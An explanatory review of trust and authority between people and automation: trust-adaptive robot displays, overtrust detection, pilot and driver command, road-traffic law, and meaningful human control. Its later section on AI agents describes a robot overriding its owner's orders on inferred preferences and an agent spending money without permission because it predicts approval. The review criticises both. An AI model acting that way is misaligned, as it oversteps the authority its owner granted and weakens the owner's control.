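Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings per mission, as fast as possible. Half of the buildings, at random, contained gunmen. Searching a building in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. In light armour, it took participants 3 seconds if the building was safe, but 23 if it wasn't, because they had to recover from an injury. A robot checked each building first and recommended heavy or light armour, and it was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, it gave only its finding and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing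 the danger level, and high transparency also added seven thermal images that participants could judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a way of choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden. It has these parts:

- Hidden states: trust is low or high, and workload is low or high.
- Observations: whether the participant follows the advice, and how long they take to decide.
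- Actions: which armour the robot recommends, whether its previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level. The controller can choose only the transparency.
- Reward: a penalty for the seconds that the armour choice costs, and another for the time spent deciding.

They fitted the model to data from 196 people who had each tried all three levels. The controller then updates its belief b about the hidden state after every choice:

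new b(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum over the possible previous states s predicts how likely each new state s′ is after action a. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that make the observation o more likely. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the advice 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. If the controller predicts an 87% chance of high trust, the model's starting value, that chance falls to about 13% when the participant rejects the advice and rises above 99.9% when they follow it.

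One click therefore almost determines the model's estimate of trust, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. The researchers fitted the trust state to compliance alone, so "high trust" in this model means little more than "likely to agree". A participant who rejects the robot's advice because a thermal image shows a gunman counts as having low trust, even though their opinion of the robot may be accurate.

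A single level of trust is also not enough in this game, because how much participants should trust the robot depends on what it recommends. When it recommends light armour, following it takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while choosing heavy armour takes 7. When it recommends heavy armour, following it takes 7 seconds, while ignoring it takes 17 on average. Without further information, participants should therefore reject every recommendation of light armour and follow every recommendation of heavy armour.

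### What did the controller do?

The total reward combines the decision reward R_T and the response-time reward R_W:

R = ζ × R_T + (1 − ζ) × R_W

A larger ζ (zeta) puts more weight on correct decisions. With ζ at 0.50, the controller mostly used medium transparency. It never used high transparency, because the images shown at that level took too long to study. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated that trust was almost certainly high, to stop participants from accepting bad advice without looking.

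After exclusions, one test of the controller had 100 participants and another had 97. High transparency, which always showed the images, produced the best decisions but slow responses. Low and medium transparency led to faster but worse decisions. The adaptive versions fell between low and high transparency on both speed and decision quality. For example, people made better but slower decisions with ζ at 0.91 than with fixed medium transparency.

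The controller lets a designer trade accuracy against speed, but it did not improve accuracy over constant high transparency. The significance tests show that the display policy mattered (p < 0.001), but they do not show that estimating trust helped. A display that switched between transparency levels at random might also have produced intermediate results. To find out how much the estimates contributed, researchers would have to compare the controller with a random display that showed the images equally often.

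Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) adapt the display in the opposite direction. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, they require an interface to give more information when trust is low and allow it to give less when trust is high. They assume that the automation works correctly, whereas Akash's robot was wrong 30% of the time. A trusting user has little to check if the automation can't fail, but may need the information most if it can. The right response to an estimate of trust therefore depends on how reliable the automation is.

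### From changing a display to taking control

Akash and colleagues suggest extending their method to automation that acts instead of advising, by redefining the observations, actions and rewards. But if the robot put the armour on the participants itself, they could no longer accept or reject its advice, and the controller would lose its only evidence about trust. A similar problem arises when a car takes over the steering. The car can still measure whether the driver resists, but the driver may resist out of distrust, out of surprise or because of a hazard that the car has missed.

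The hidden states would have to include the driver's readiness to take over, because a driver can trust a car very little and still be unable to do so. The model would also need to represent who has control, how fast the car is going and how much time is left, because taking or returning control changes where the car is a second later. In the armour game, by contrast, changing the display couldn't affect whether a building contained gunmen.

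The reward would have to count false interventions and the risk of each handover. The researchers would then need new data on how people react when the machine takes control, including when it should not, because data on reactions to thermal images would not help much.

Their method for calculating the policy would also need to change. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the hidden state will become known after the next action, so it assigns no value to actions that are useful only for the information they reveal. This shortcut is tolerable when a mistake wastes a few seconds, but before a car hands control to its driver, checking whether the driver is awake may be the system's most valuable action.

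### When overtrust is rare

If overtrust is rare, most of even a fairly accurate detector's interventions will be mistaken. Emergency detection has the same problem. Suppose a system checks drivers 10,000 times, and they are overtrusting the automation in 100 of those checks. If the detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will intervene correctly 90 times and mistakenly 495 times, so only about 15% of its interventions will be correct.

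| Occasions with overtrust | Correct interventions | False interventions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector in the middle row classifies 95% of occasions correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time. To make at least as many correct interventions as false ones, the middle-row detector would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

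Interventions that are usually wrong can still be worthwhile if each one does little harm. If 15% of interventions are correct, intervening is justified when missing a case of overtrust does more than 5.5 times as much harm as intervening wrongly. A short text prompt could easily meet that condition, but a week without automatic steering might not.

Waiting for repeated evidence helps. If the system acted only after two flags, and its errors on the two checks were independent, it would make 81 correct interventions and about 25 false ones, so 77% of its interventions would be correct. But the errors probably won't be independent. For example, a driver whose sunglasses hide her eyes from the camera will look inattentive on every check.

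### One fault, two wrong judgements

A system that judges a person using its own sensors may misjudge both the situation and the person because of a single fault. Suppose a car's camera mistakes a line of repaired asphalt for the edge of the lane. The car steers towards the wrong place, and the driver steers back. In the camera data, the car appears to be staying in its lane while the driver drifts out of it, and the driver's performance looks worse the harder he corrects. The fault makes the car seem more able than it is and the driver less able, so the car gives itself more authority when it should have less.

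If MCAS had assessed the pilots, which it did not, its faulty angle-of-attack sensor would have made a captain who was trying to save the aircraft appear to be about to stall it.

Akash's controller is vulnerable to a similar error because its designers set the robot's reliability in advance. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the policy is to raise trust. If a damaged sensor made most of those recommendations wrong, participants would start to reject them, and the controller would classify this as low trust and act to raise it. The model does account for whether the last recommendation was right, but only because searching the building revealed this. When a car blocks a lane change, there is seldom comparable evidence of whether the block was right.

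A better design treats disagreement as evidence that the machine may be wrong too. Suppose a car and an alert driver are each right 95% of the time about whether a lane is clear, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the car's confidence in its own judgement should fall from 95% to 50%. If the driver is right only 80% of the time, the car's confidence should fall to about 83%. This correction works only if the car estimates the driver's accuracy from something other than the disputed judgement, such as a camera facing the driver or a record of earlier driving.

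Even separate sensors don't help if the car doesn't account for conditions, such as darkness, that impair both the driver and the car. If it detects only the driver's difficulty, it may take over when it can't do the task either.

### When each adapts to the other

A system that acts on its estimate of trust changes the behaviour it is measuring. In Feng's roadworks example, the driver looked ahead because the car told him to, so his glance is weaker evidence of attention than an unprompted one. A model trained on unprompted glances may still predict accurately where drivers look but become less reliable for judging what they understand. Drivers also adapt to the system, like the Tesla owners who learned to answer reminders by nudging the wheel.

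The two adjustments can add up to an overcorrection. Suppose a document needs 10 checks, and a reviewer and an AI assistant do three each. Both notice that four checks are missing, and next time each does four more. They now do 14 in total, four too many, so both cut back by four and end up with six again. Either correction would have been right if the other had kept doing the same number of checks. The cycle stops if only one of them adjusts or if each corrects half of the difference.

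A loop can also push steadily in one direction. Halin and colleagues caution that more automation may make the driver less involved. If the car responds by doing still more, it could gradually leave him with nothing to do, until it reaches a situation it can't handle. The car might estimate his state accurately at every step and still make him less ready to take over.

Akash and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They fitted their model to people who saw one transparency level for a whole mission, but the finished controller sometimes switched levels rapidly from one building to the next. The model doesn't account for how people react to the switching itself.

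To detect such effects, designers have to test the whole loop, not just the detector's accuracy on old recordings. Feng recommends randomised comparisons of interventions in simulators, and records of what the system did, including when it gave no prompt. Without those records, prompts could appear to help only because the car gave them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers. Feng also recommends testing a model on new ways of interacting as well as on new drivers. A detector that works well while the car only sends reminders may fail once drivers learn that the car can also take control.

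## Who should have the final say, and who answers for the result?

Even if a car could judge its driver perfectly, someone would still have to decide which of them should prevail when they disagree. The traditional answer in human factors is that the person should, because the person answers for the result. This is the main principle of human-centred automation, which Inagaki and Sheridan associate with David Woods and Charles Billings.

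### Why keep the person in command?

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) notes that American regulations make an airline's pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant almost unlimited authority to match. Billings argues that pilots can't command an aircraft unless they are involved in flying or managing it, and they can't be involved unless they know what it is doing. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably.

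Billings' standard requires much more than an off switch. The Lion Air pilots had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but Boeing hadn't told them that MCAS existed, so by that standard they were not fully in command.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned the principle into a design rule. The FAA's *Automation* requires that automated systems never remove the user from the command role, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. The risk of failure is a practical reason that weakens as automation improves, but responsibility is a matter of fairness and would still apply if automation hardly ever failed.

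In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls that Billings made the fairness argument about air traffic controllers. Billings said that we will hold the controller responsible in the end, and that we can't do so for something the controller doesn't have full authority over.

The practical argument for giving people the final say is that they may know something the sensors don't detect. Billings gives the example of a United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989 after a catastrophic engine failure. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined, and people can improvise. In 1991, Billings doubted that computers would ever be as flexible. Software has improved enormously since then, but the argument holds as long as the person is sometimes better informed. On Qantas Flight 72, the crew could see from their other instruments that the aircraft wasn't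 close to stalling, while the flight computers acted as if it were.

Leaving pilots in command has also worked well in at least one kind of emergency. Billings reports that far fewer airliners flew into the ground under their pilots' control after ground proximity warning systems arrived in 1975. These systems alert the crew but don't fly the aircraft. Billings compares earlier and later years, so other improvements may account for some of the decline. But the US Air Force found that warnings did not prevent enough of these crashes in fighters. One likely reason is that airliners have two pilots, who seldom pass out, and usually approach the ground less steeply than fighters do.

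Another argument for human command is that skills fade without use. Automation tends to take over the easy parts of a job, which leaves people with the hard parts and less practice. This is a good reason to worry about cars that drive themselves for hours at a time, but not about emergency braking, which takes away almost no practice.

Having authority doesn't guarantee that people stay involved, though. Billings describes two crashes, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crew had all the authority they needed to prevent the accident but apparently did not check that the aircraft was properly set up for take-off. An automatic warning should have caught the omission, but it failed. Airlines had introduced such warnings as a backup to the crew's own checks, and after years of reliable service some crews had come to depend on them.

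### Authority that nobody can use

Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to someone who can't exercise it. To do so, a person has to notice the danger, understand it and foresee what will happen next, and even someone who does all this correctly may run out of time. They ask whether a machine that detects that the person is too late should do nothing just because nobody has ordered it to act.

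The takeover times that Stanton and colleagues summarise show that drivers can have this authority without being able to use it. If a car hands over control 2.5 seconds before a crash, roughly half of its drivers won't have resumed control by the time it crashes. They all have full authority over the car, and under the traditional principle they are all responsible.

Billings' argument from fairness can support the opposite conclusion. If it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they can't control, a designer can give them control, or a court or legislature can stop holding them responsible. Billings assumed the controller would be blamed. When an emergency leaves two seconds to act, it makes more sense to let the car brake and hold its manufacturer responsible for how well it brakes.

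The two sides' positions overlap. Billings accepted that automation must do tasks too urgent for people. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest pairing the machine's power to take control with the person's power to take it back, as soft protection does. Inagaki describes similar guidelines from Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a national programme that began in 1991. The guidelines require an assistance system to act in line with the driver's intent and to let the driver override it.

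But permission to take back control does little to protect drivers' authority if they can't use it in practice. Inagaki doubts that a driver could correct emergency braking within a few seconds, and strong steering guidance can be nearly as hard to resist as an outright override. After a crash, a manufacturer could still point out that the driver was free to resist. Soft protection can therefore shift the blame to drivers without giving them much control.

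A better test of authority is how many people can use it in the time they would really have. Designers can measure this in a simulator by making the automation fail and counting the drivers who correct it. If only one in ten succeeds, it would be unfair to treat the other nine as if they chose the outcome.

### From constant control to driverless cars

International law began with the traditional principle that the driver is in control. Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances" and to be able to perform any manoeuvre at any time. Another article requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Inagaki considers warnings fully compatible with the Convention because the driver decides whether to heed them, but automatic braking less compatible because the car decides.

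An amendment that took effect on 23 March 2016 dealt with this problem. According to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, the amendment explicitly allowed technology that transfers driving tasks to the vehicle, provided it conforms to UN vehicle regulations or the driver can override it or switch it off. The official text appears in the Tractatenblad (2016), the Dutch treaty series.

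The amendment accepts a system if it meets the UN regulations or if the driver can override it, so either condition is enough. The amendment therefore treats technical approval as a substitute for the driver's final say. Drivers lose little by this if regulators test the system well, but if regulators approve a bad system that can't be overridden, drivers lose their only defence against it.

The next amendment removed the need for a human driver. Article 34 bis, set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), treats a vehicle as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its use. The system must exercise sustained "dynamic control", which includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road and responding to events.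 The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*.

This article doesn't cover emergency braking. A United Nations explanatory note states that the article excludes systems that only influence how a vehicle is driven, which remain under the 2016 rules. The law thus distinguishes a brief intervention in someone's driving from a machine that does all the driving.

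Article 34 bis applies only in countries that have the necessary rules, so a car that legally drives itself in one country could need a human driver in another. The article doesn't specify who answers for a crash. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) describes the article as the first binding international law on automated vehicles, and explains that each country can decide how to ensure that someone still fulfils the driver's usual duties. The older 1949 convention on road traffic, which some countries still apply, stayed as it was. The British government thought that both conventions were already flexible enough.

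On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and make a structured case that their driverless system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

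In under 60 years, the duty to keep a car safe has partly shifted from the driver to the companies that build the car and the officials who approve it. It has shifted least for partly automated cars, which legally still have a driver.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers and engineers have tried to say what human control could mean when nobody is steering. Under their proposal, called meaningful human control, a person doesn't have to operate a machine at every moment. George and colleagues set out its two conditions:

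- Tracking: the machine's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person.

Emergency braking can meet the tracking condition even though it acts without the driver's consent at that moment. A distracted driver still has a strong reason to avoid the car ahead, and automatic braking fits that reason when the driver fails to brake. A truck that brakes for the shadow of an overpass fails the condition because nobody has a reason to stop for a shadow. MCAS also failed it when it pushed the nose down while the captain was trying to climb.

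Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. George and colleagues note that a car might respond to the immediate reasons of its driver or to the more distant ones of manufacturers and governments. A speed limiter that the driver can't override responds very well to lawmakers' reasons and very badly to those of a driver who is late for work. The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority, which is the hardest part of deciding who has the final say.

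The tracing condition runs into what philosophers call the responsibility gap. We usually hold people responsible only for things they could control and knew enough about. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a woman named Jacinta whose self-driving car takes a detour down a tree-lined street. Because of striped shadows on the road, the car is slow to detect a small child. It then alerts Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child. Jacinta couldn't have prevented the injury by then, and the engineers didn't foresee it.

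Porter argues that responsibility goes back to the decision to delegate. Jacinta delegated the driving to the car, and other people designed and approved it for that purpose, so the harm is attributable to all of them even though none controlled it at the time. Porter would also blame them if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of using the car didn't justify that risk.

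This account sensibly holds Jacinta responsible for choosing to let the car drive, and not for failing to do the impossible in the last two seconds. But she knew far less than the engineers did about how shadows affect the sensors, so an equal share of the blame would be hard to justify. Her share should also depend on what the manufacturer told her, because a company that advertises a car as self-driving can't fairly blame its customers for believing it.

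### Whom do people blame?

The public seems to judge drivers harshly when partly automated cars crash. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked people how responsible the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer were for such crashes. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

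This result supports Inagaki and Sheridan's worry that blame will fall on people who had authority but no chance to use it. It also means that explaining the driver's difficulty may not change anyone's mind, since these participants already understood it. A more charitable interpretation is that they blamed the driver for an earlier choice, such as relying on the automation or not watching the road. That would be close to Porter's view, except that Porter would also scrutinize the people who designed and approved the car.

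Opinions in a study don't determine who pays compensation or goes to prison, but jurors are drawn from the public and may share them. A manufacturer that expects drivers to take the blame also has less reason to fix a system that hands over control too late. Recording who had control, what the car detected and how much notice it gave the driver would make it easier to assign blame fairly.

Drivers may feel less responsible for what a partly automated car does, even while everyone else continues to blame them. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which the more automation there was, the less people felt they were causing events. They explain that people who don't feel they caused something are less likely to accept responsibility for it.

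### Should a machine obey a mistaken order?

The question of final say arises in a more general form with AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks by taking its own actions. Some of the orders an agent gets from its owner will be mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that has to learn its owner's preferences from the owner's orders. The robot can carry out each order literally, or it can act on the preferences it infers.

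"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the owner's preferences can always do better than one that simply obeys. Suppose, for example, that someone prefers trains to taxis but orders a taxi by mistake in 20% of bookings. An obedient robot books the right transport 80% of the time. A robot that ignores today's order and follows the majority of the previous nine orders is right 98% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

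The advantage depends on the robot's model of the person. Milli and colleagues also found that the robot performs worse when it is wrong about which things its owner cares about or how rational the owner is. Suppose the traveller prefers a taxi when carrying heavy luggage, but the robot's model doesn't include luggage, and the traveller had none on the nine earlier trips. When the traveller has a heavy suitcase and orders a taxi, the robot will nearly always treat the order as a mistake and book the train.

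| Trips with heavy luggage | Obedient robot is right | Inferring robot is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% |
| 20% | 80% | 79% |
| 30% | 80% | 69% |

The inferring robot loses its advantage once luggage trips make up about 19% of the total. More data from trips without luggage would not help, because after 100 of them the robot would estimate an even higher probability that its owner prefers trains, and would be even more likely to dismiss an order for a taxi. A car has the same problem when it treats a driver's swerve as an error and blocks it because it hasn't detected the debris the driver is avoiding.

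Milli and colleagues suggest a middle course in which robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. They also study how a robot might detect that its model is wrong. It would be easier for the travel robot to ask. A message like "You usually take the train. Do you want a taxi today?" takes a few seconds and prevents both kinds of mistake. The case for an override on the road depends heavily on having no time to ask, but an agent that books travel or edits documents usually has time.

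### Acting beyond what anyone authorised

An agent can also take authority without disobeying anyone. Suppose its owner asks it to find a cheap flight, and it buys a non-refundable ticket because it predicts that the owner would approve. It has spent money without permission. A car that brakes in an emergency, by contrast, received that authority in advance from the designers and regulators who defined when it may act.

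An agent shouldn't buy a ticket without its owner's approval, even if it correctly predicts that the owner will want it. The owner may be happy with the ticket and still not want software that buys things whenever its confidence is high enough. The agent is also most likely to misjudge its owner's wishes in unfamiliar situations, where it has seen few of their orders. Its permissions therefore shouldn't depend on its confidence. A separate program can block every payment the owner hasn't approved, regardless of the agent's confidence.

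Such a block enforces a change of authority in the person's favour, and it works better than asking someone to watch the agent and step in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other physical machines, warns that human intervention offers little protection if it comes too late or if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. A supervisor whose agent takes hundreds of actions a minute is in much the same position as a driver with two seconds to take over. The supervisor therefore has to approve any action that would be hard to undo before the agent takes it.

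Stopping the machine isn't always safe either. According to the survey, a robot may be balancing or carrying a load when it is told to stop. Its designers have to plan a safe way for it to finish or break off its task, just as a car has to pull onto the shoulder before it stops.

### How far should an override reach?

Emergency braking gives automation only limited authority. It deals with one danger that almost every driver wants to avoid, engineers can test it on a track, and it returns control to the driver within seconds. It also protects people outside the car. Human-centred automation concentrates on the operator, but a pedestrian in front of the car never agreed to depend on the driver's judgement, so the driver has a much weaker claim to the final say when someone else will be hurt.

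Success at one task does not justify giving an automated system a larger role. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that any claim of trustworthiness holds only for a particular system, task, environment and division of authority, and may no longer hold when one of them changes. For example, reliable braking for stationary vehicles is not evidence that a car can decide whether its owner is fit to drive, and the braking itself may need to be tested again after a software update.

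General authority over people's decisions would be far harder to test. Engineers can count the collisions a car failed to prevent, but they have no comparable count for a machine that may overrule its owner whenever it predicts a better life for them. People disagree about what a better life is, and someone who is overruled may never learn how their own choice would have turned out. An assistant that holds a suspicious payment for an hour can check with its owner and then release the money. If it could decide what its owner may buy, it would need to be right about far more than fraud, and the owner would have no obvious way to prove it wrong.

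## Can a system override people without losing their trust?

If a car overrides its driver and brakes for the shadow of an overpass, she has learned about a real fault and should trust the car less afterward. The designer should fix the sensor rather than try to change her opinion.

Suppose instead that the car blocked a lane change because of a motorcycle in her blind spot, which she never saw. The intervention was correct, but to her the steering failed for no reason, so she may now trust the car less than it deserves. Or suppose she did see the motorcycle a moment later. She may then trust the car too much and check her mirrors less often because she expects it to intervene again.

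A designer who tracks only average trust could miss this, because losses among some drivers and gains among others can cancel out. Ideally, trust would fall after a mistaken override, remain after a correct one, and never exceed what the system can do.

### How trust changes from one event to the next

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured people's trust in an algorithm after every trial of a memory test, rather than once at the end, as researchers often do. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read the algorithm's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

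| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. If people reacted to overrides in the same proportion, a system would need about three correct interventions for every false one to keep trust steady. In the worked example for emergency braking, even the best sensors brake wrongly 98 times for every 93 accidents they prevent, so drivers who reacted this way would trust the car less and less, even if the braking was well worth having.

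False overrides may damage trust more than the table suggests, because Yang's participants could ignore a bad recommendation, whereas a driver can't ignore a car that is already braking. However, participants' uneven reactions did not stop them from trusting better algorithms more. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the algorithm that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% one and 82 for the 90% one. People who see many results can apparently recover from overreacting to a single error, but a driver who experiences two overrides in ten years sees too few to do the same.

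The participants also penalized the algorithm less for errors that did no harm. When they had first chosen correctly and then received bad advice, the algorithm lost 3.7 points if they kept their choice and 5.0 if the advice misled them. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. A driver with the same bias would forgive a needless automatic stop on an empty road more readily than one that led another car to hit her from behind, even if the same sensor fault caused both.

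When people lose trust in one system, they can also lose trust in others that work well. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen et al., 2023) describes a study of people supervising four drones whose software classified images. When participants knew that one drone's software was right only 70% of the time, they also trusted the other three less, although those made no mistakes. A car that brakes for shadows might also make its driver doubt a good lane-keeping system.

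### Why a correct override gets little credit

Yang's participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was right. A driver whose car blocks a lane change rarely gets such feedback, because she sees no collision whether or not the car was right to block it.

A driver's confidence in her own decision makes it harder for a system to override her without losing her trust. In the memory test, good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's own mistake, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a correct first choice. People gave the algorithm more credit when they knew they would have failed without it. A driver who starts a lane change usually believes the lane is clear, so a correct block looks to her like bad advice that contradicts a good decision.

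Her suspicion may be reasonable. In the worked example for lane changes, hard protection prevents about 9 accidents and blocks 90 safe lane changes. A driver who assumed every block was a mistake would be right about 91% of the time. A message saying only that the car had detected danger shouldn't change her mind much, because she would get the same message after a false block. She needs evidence she can check, such as a picture of the motorcycle.

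Emergency braking has an advantage here because the obstacle is usually in front of the driver, so she may be able to see what prompted the braking even when it was unnecessary. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) similarly distinguishes between false collision alarms, which go off at random and make no sense to the driver, and unnecessary ones, which respond to a real situation that the system classifies as hazardous but the driver doesn't. The two kinds affected trust and compliance differently in the simulator, so treating all needless interventions as the same kind of error may poorly predict how drivers will react.

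### Do emergency systems make people rely on them too much?

Inagaki offers a way to predict when a driver will overtrust a system, or expect too much of it. He distinguishes overtrust from overreliance, in which the driver wrongly decides to depend on the system as a result, and analyses each along two dimensions.

The first dimension of overtrust is which aspect of the system the driver overrates. Drivers can overrate its performance, assuming it will handle everything because it has so far. They can overrate the process by which it works, for example by never opening the manual and supposing the details don't matter. They can also overrate its purpose, assuming it must have a good reason for whatever it is doing. A driver who makes this last mistake would accept even a false override without question.

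The other dimension of overtrust is how often the driver sees the system act. For overreliance, the dimensions are what the driver gains by relying on the system and how much time is left to intervene if it goes wrong. Inagaki uses them to compare adaptive cruise control with emergency braking:

| | Adaptive cruise control | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| How often the driver sees it act | Daily | Rarely |
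| What the driver gains by relying on it | A rest, or attention to spare for finding the way | Nothing useful in the few seconds it acts |
| Time to intervene if it goes wrong | Usually enough | Almost none |

On this analysis, emergency braking should cause little overreliance, contrary to Japanese regulators' fears. Some participants in Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project wanted the risk studied more closely before the regulators' caution deprived drivers, especially older ones, of a car that could act if they didn't.

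Over a whole journey, however, a driver who counts on the car to brake can gain something, such as time to read messages, so the same framework predicts more overreliance. The lack of time to intervene also doesn't deter drivers who overtrust the braking, because they don't consider that it might fail.

Rarely seeing the system act may not protect drivers either. It gives them little reason to trust the system, but also few chances to discover its limits. Inagaki acknowledges that people can trust something without concrete evidence, and a car dealer's assurance might be enough.

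A simulator study, *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020), supports that worry. Experienced and novice drivers tried to pass through intersections in a car without driver assistance, and they did less to protect themselves when they believed that an approaching car had automatic braking. They were relying on equipment in someone else's car, which on a real road they could observe even less than its owner can. The study also cites earlier evidence that people who use driver-assistance systems adapt their driving for the worse.

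The regulators were therefore right that people may drive less carefully when they expect a machine to brake, but the PARTS crash data suggest that this effect has been too small to cancel the benefit of emergency braking. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) notes that, in automated driving, reliability promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring. Making overrides more reliable would reduce the trust lost to false interventions, but could also lead more people to expect the system to rescue them.

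### Acting late, giving way and preparing people

The best evidence for acting late comes from real overrides. F-16 pilots generally trusted their ground collision avoidance system, which pulls up only at the last moment. But the system also showed them warning arrows and flew a manoeuvre they already knew, so we can't tell how much of their trust came from the timing. Hobbs and Li add that designers should be able to adjust how much risk such a system allows, because what counts as a nuisance varies by mission.

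Acting late can also lead people to trust the system too much, because a last-second rescue is memorable and may convince them that the machine will always step in. If acting late also makes interventions rare, people get fewer chances to correct that impression.

Researchers have also tested soft protection with real overrides, though only in simulators. Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer it to hard protection, but drivers in the 2012 Tsukuba experiment found the two equally acceptable. These ratings don't show how trust develops over months. Soft protection carries the risk that a driver will push through the resistance when the car is right, but it could also help her calibrate her trust. If she pushes through and finds the lane empty, she learns that the car was wrong, which she might never find out under a hard block.

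Explanation and practice beforehand should mainly make a correct override less surprising. Hobbs and Li write that operators form a better impression of a system when they see it behave the way it was explained to them. The F-16 test pilots had watched their system work many times. Few drivers have felt their car brake by itself, but a test drive could show them what it is like.

Bundeswehr University Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes drives of this kind. The driver passes a roadside structure several times without incident before a cube-shaped object suddenly flies into the car's path and triggers the emergency brake. In other tests, the brake activates by mistake. The researchers recorded steering, eye movements and accelerator use, but describe no measurements of trust.

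The university's researchers also point out that hard braking throws the driver forward, which can push her foot further down on the accelerator. If the car obeyed the pedal as soon as it released the brakes, it would lurch towards whatever it had just avoided. Even if the car was right to brake, the lurch could look like a malfunction and lose the driver's trust. After a number of trials, designers made drivers move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would drive on.

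Practice can also cause overtrust. If every demonstration ends with the car stopping just in time, drivers will learn to expect that it always will. A better demonstration would include an obstacle that the car fails to detect, with a soft target and a safe speed, so that drivers experience the failure. Telling drivers about the car's limits doesn't seem to be enough, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study were told and still hit the obstacle.

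### Does it help to explain afterwards?

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explaining a justified refusal, which is similar to an override but not the same. Thirty-eight people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate that they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called because it was helping someone evacuate the building, which the players couldn't see. It told half of them only "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone get out first. In both cases it was available again 30 seconds later.

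| Message | Trust before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust, rated from 1 to 10, at first fell by a similar amount in both groups. By the end of the game, players who received the explanation had regained nearly all of their lost trust, while the others had regained about half. The difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A designer who measured trust only in the first minute after an override could wrongly conclude that explaining it didn't help.

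A longer questionnaire gave weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points from before to after the game in the group without an explanation, and by 5.79 points in the group with one. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the difference between them is too small to show much benefit. The explanation may also have looked good partly because the alternative, "I'm busy", was a rude message to read during a fire.

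The refusal also left the players free to do what they could on their own. A car that blocks the steering stops the driver from acting, which may cause more resentment. The players couldn't check the robot's explanation, so a false one might have worked just as well. An explanation that restores trust helps people calibrate that trust only if it is true.

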